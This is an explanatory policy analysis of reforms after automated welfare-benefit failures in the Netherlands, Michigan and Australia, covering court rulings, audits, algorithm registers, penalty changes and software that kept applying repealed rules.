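In July 2020 the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, sixteen years after the Council of State had recommended one. Of the reforms, this one addresses the harm most directly. A family that stood to lose €10,000 over a missing €200 receipt could now invoke both the clause and the proportional rule of 2019.

In February 2022 the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State also changed its approach, announcing that it would examine more closely whether a decision's harm is out of proportion to its purpose. In March 2023 it accepted that judges can sometimes depart from a binding provision of an act if the case involves special circumstances that parliament did not take into account. These rulings make it harder for officials to tell a minister that the law leaves no choice. But they are case law, so the same court could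 later narrow them.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 recommended larger changes, including letting judges test acts of parliament against the constitution, which Article 120 forbids. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, had been more cautious in October 2021, suggesting only that the Netherlands consider this. The Commission found serious failings in every branch of the Dutch state, but thought that the country's checks had worked in the end and that constitutional review would be a profound change.

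The coalition that took office in July 2024 promised to lift the ban and set up a constitutional court, but it collapsed in June 2025 before parliament had voted on an amendment. Amending the Dutch constitution requires two rounds of voting with a House election in between, and a two-thirds majority in the second round, so it takes years even when the government supports the change.

Constitutional review might not have helped the parents much, because judges had interpreted the benefits acts as requiring the all-or-nothing rule and could abandon that interpretation without a constitutional change. Dutch courts could also already set aside an act that conflicted with a human rights treaty, including the right to property, but did not do so for these families.

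The inquiry also proposed taking the judicial role away from the Council of State, but the Division was still part of the Council in December 2026. Separating them would address the complaint that a court inside an advisory body looks partial, but it would not necessarily have produced better rulings.

The inquiry's third structural proposal, a stronger Data Protection Authority, has more merit because more investigators could shorten delays like the one over the tax administration's use of nationality. The authority had already set up a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms in January 2023, a year before the inquiry reported. The unit's budget started at €1 million a year and was due to reach €3.6 million in 2026, which is small given that its work covers algorithms across the whole economy.

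The Dutch government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses in December 2022. Publication was voluntary at first, and many organisations were slow to add their algorithms. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 70 public bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. An entry on the benefits department's risk model might have led someone to question, years earlier, its use of nationality. But even a complete register would not have mentioned the all-or-nothing rule, because the rule was not an algorithm.

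Since 2021, Dutch ministries have published the internal notes behind a minister's decision together with the letter to parliament, which should make incomplete answers easier to spot. Sandra Palmen's memo would still not have been published, because her managers never sent it to the minister. The government also returned to the old idea of paying childcare organisations directly. It first aimed to do this by 2025, then 2027, and by 2025 had moved the date to 2029.

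### What Michigan changed

In December 2016, Michigan's legislature passed a law barring the unemployment agency from finding that someone committed fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally. The law binds future directors, unlike the change the agency made voluntarily in August 2015.

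The law does not guarantee a proper investigation, since the agency later reversed 44 per cent of the old fraud findings that an investigator had also handled. It would be stronger if it said what evidence of intent the employee must have.

In December 2017 the state also cut the penalty, from four times the overpayment to the amount of the overpayment for a first offence and one and a half times for later ones. The man in the earlier example, wrongly accused over $2,400, would have faced a demand of

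$2,400 + $2,400 = $4,800

instead of $12,000. That is still $4,800 too much, but the agency now gains much less from a false accusation.

In November 2021 the Auditor General reported that the agency had paid an estimated $3.9 billion in emergency pandemic benefits to people who did not qualify, because its eligibility criteria did not match the federal rules. By then the agency had asked hundreds of thousands of people to prove their eligibility a second time. In 2022 claimants sued, alleging that it was collecting supposed overpayments from people whose appeals it had not yet resolved. The state later settled for $55 million.

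These claimants had mostly not been accused of fraud, so the 2016 law did not help them. It stopped the agency from repeating one mistake but did not give anyone outside the agency the job of checking whether its demands for money were right. The 2021 audit, like the 2011 audit, mainly counted money that the agency should not have paid out.

In 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to build a successor to MiDAS for about $78 million, with completion planned for 2025. It is unclear whether the new system has fully replaced MiDAS. Replacing it would make little difference in any case, because the agency had already removed the worst rule from MiDAS in 2015 and could program that rule into new software.

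### Income apportionment in Australia

From 2004 to 2020 Australia's benefits agency made another mistake about when people had earned their money. An employer's pay fortnight often straddles two benefit fortnights. The law required the agency to count earnings in the benefit fortnight in which the person first earned, derived or received them, but payslips often did not show the days worked. The agency therefore spread the pay evenly over the days of the pay period, a method called income apportionment. It had the power to ask employers for the missing details but chose not to do so routinely.

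Suppose that a woman earns A$700 in a pay fortnight and does all the work in its first four days, which fall in one benefit fortnight. The other ten days fall in the next. With the illustrative rates used earlier (a free area of A$100 and a taper of 50 cents), her benefit should fall by

0.50 × (A$700 − A$100) = A$300

Apportionment puts A$200 of her pay in the first benefit fortnight and A$500 in the second, and reduces her benefit by

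0.50 × (A$200 − A$100) + 0.50 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$250

She receives A$50 too much. Someone with higher earnings could receive too little, because a large sum earned in one fortnight can reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero, but the same sum spread over two fortnights can reduce both payments. The errors were much smaller than under Robodebt, but they affected people for 16 years.

The Ombudsman's office handled this case much better than it had handled Robodebt. In August 2023, a month after the Royal Commission reported, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his view that the practice had been unlawful. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled against the agency's method, and the department paused recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. In 2025 the Full Federal Court confirmed that the practice had been illegal, though for different reasons, and found that a 2020 change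 in the law happened to make it valid from then on.

The new tribunal's president made the problem his first systemic referral to the Administrative Review Council, in December 2024. The council met in March 2025 and declined to hold an inquiry. The courts and the department were already dealing with the matter, so an inquiry might have added little, but the decision shows that the council can turn down a systemic referral from the tribunal.

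The government then legislated a compensation scheme, costing A$286 million in total, instead of recalculating every case. That is a defensible choice for old errors of a few dollars a fortnight when the payslips no longer exist. In November 2025 the High Court gave a recipient permission to appeal. But none of the bodies involved had noticed the error while it was happening, and the Ombudsman reported on the earlier illegality more than two years after the practice had become lawful.

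### Cancelled payments for jobseekers

The next case is more worrying, because the government broke the law while the Royal Commission was sitting. Australians on unemployment benefit have to meet conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. A system called the Targeted Compliance Framework records breaches, gives demerit points and can suspend or cancel payments. From April 2022, the law made certain cancellations discretionary, so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. Nobody reprogrammed the system, which kept cancelling payments as if cancellation were still mandatory.

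Nearly 1,000 people lost their payments in this way before the department stopped in 2024. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the practice had been contrary to law, and that the department had also failed for three years to introduce a framework of digital protections that the law required. He said that losing income even briefly could be "catastrophic" for people who have too little for food and rent.

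The consultancy Deloitte, which the department had hired to check the whole framework, could not give an assurance that any part of it complied with the law. In one quarter, 194,670 of the 641,135 people subject to the framework's conditions, about 30 per cent, had a payment suspended. By one estimate, a counting error had put about 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled. The law gave them 28 days to get back in touch with their employment service, counted from when the service first notified them of the failure, but the system counted from the failure itself.

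The reformed checks did some good here. The Ombudsman said plainly that the practice was unlawful, which his predecessor had not done in 2017, and published a second report on the system's fairness in December 2025. The department also paused several kinds of cancellation, although it planned to resume some of them from 26 October 2026. The tribunal did not detect or refer the problem. This is not very surprising, because people who lose a payment tend to spend their time getting it back, and a suspension that ends after a few days leaves little to appeal.

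The fault would have been easy to find before anyone lost money, by comparing the amended section of the act with the software rule that carried it out and checking whether an official still had a decision to make. The new rules on legal advice in budget proposals do not require this check, because they apply when ministers approve a measure, not when programmers put it into software. Publishing the system's business rules, as the Royal Commission had recommended, would have let a welfare lawyer make the comparison.

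### Errors at the Dutch employee insurance agency

In the Dutch case, it became public in 2024 that UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits to Dutch employees, had miscalculated disability benefits for years. Some people had received too little and others too much. The case did not involve an accusation of fraud or a disputed rule.

The government's response suggests that it had learned something from the childcare benefits scandal. The responsible minister decided that people would not have to repay money that UWV had overpaid them because of its own errors. Ten years earlier, parents had to repay a whole year's benefit because of an error that the childcare agency might have made.

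The Netherlands Court of Audit reported on UWV's errors in December 2025, more than a year after they became public. The most prominent Dutch reform proposals would not have revealed them sooner, because a constitutional court does not recalculate benefits and the algorithm register does not cover mistakes that staff make by hand. An auditor who recalculated a random sample of UWV's decisions could have found the errors.
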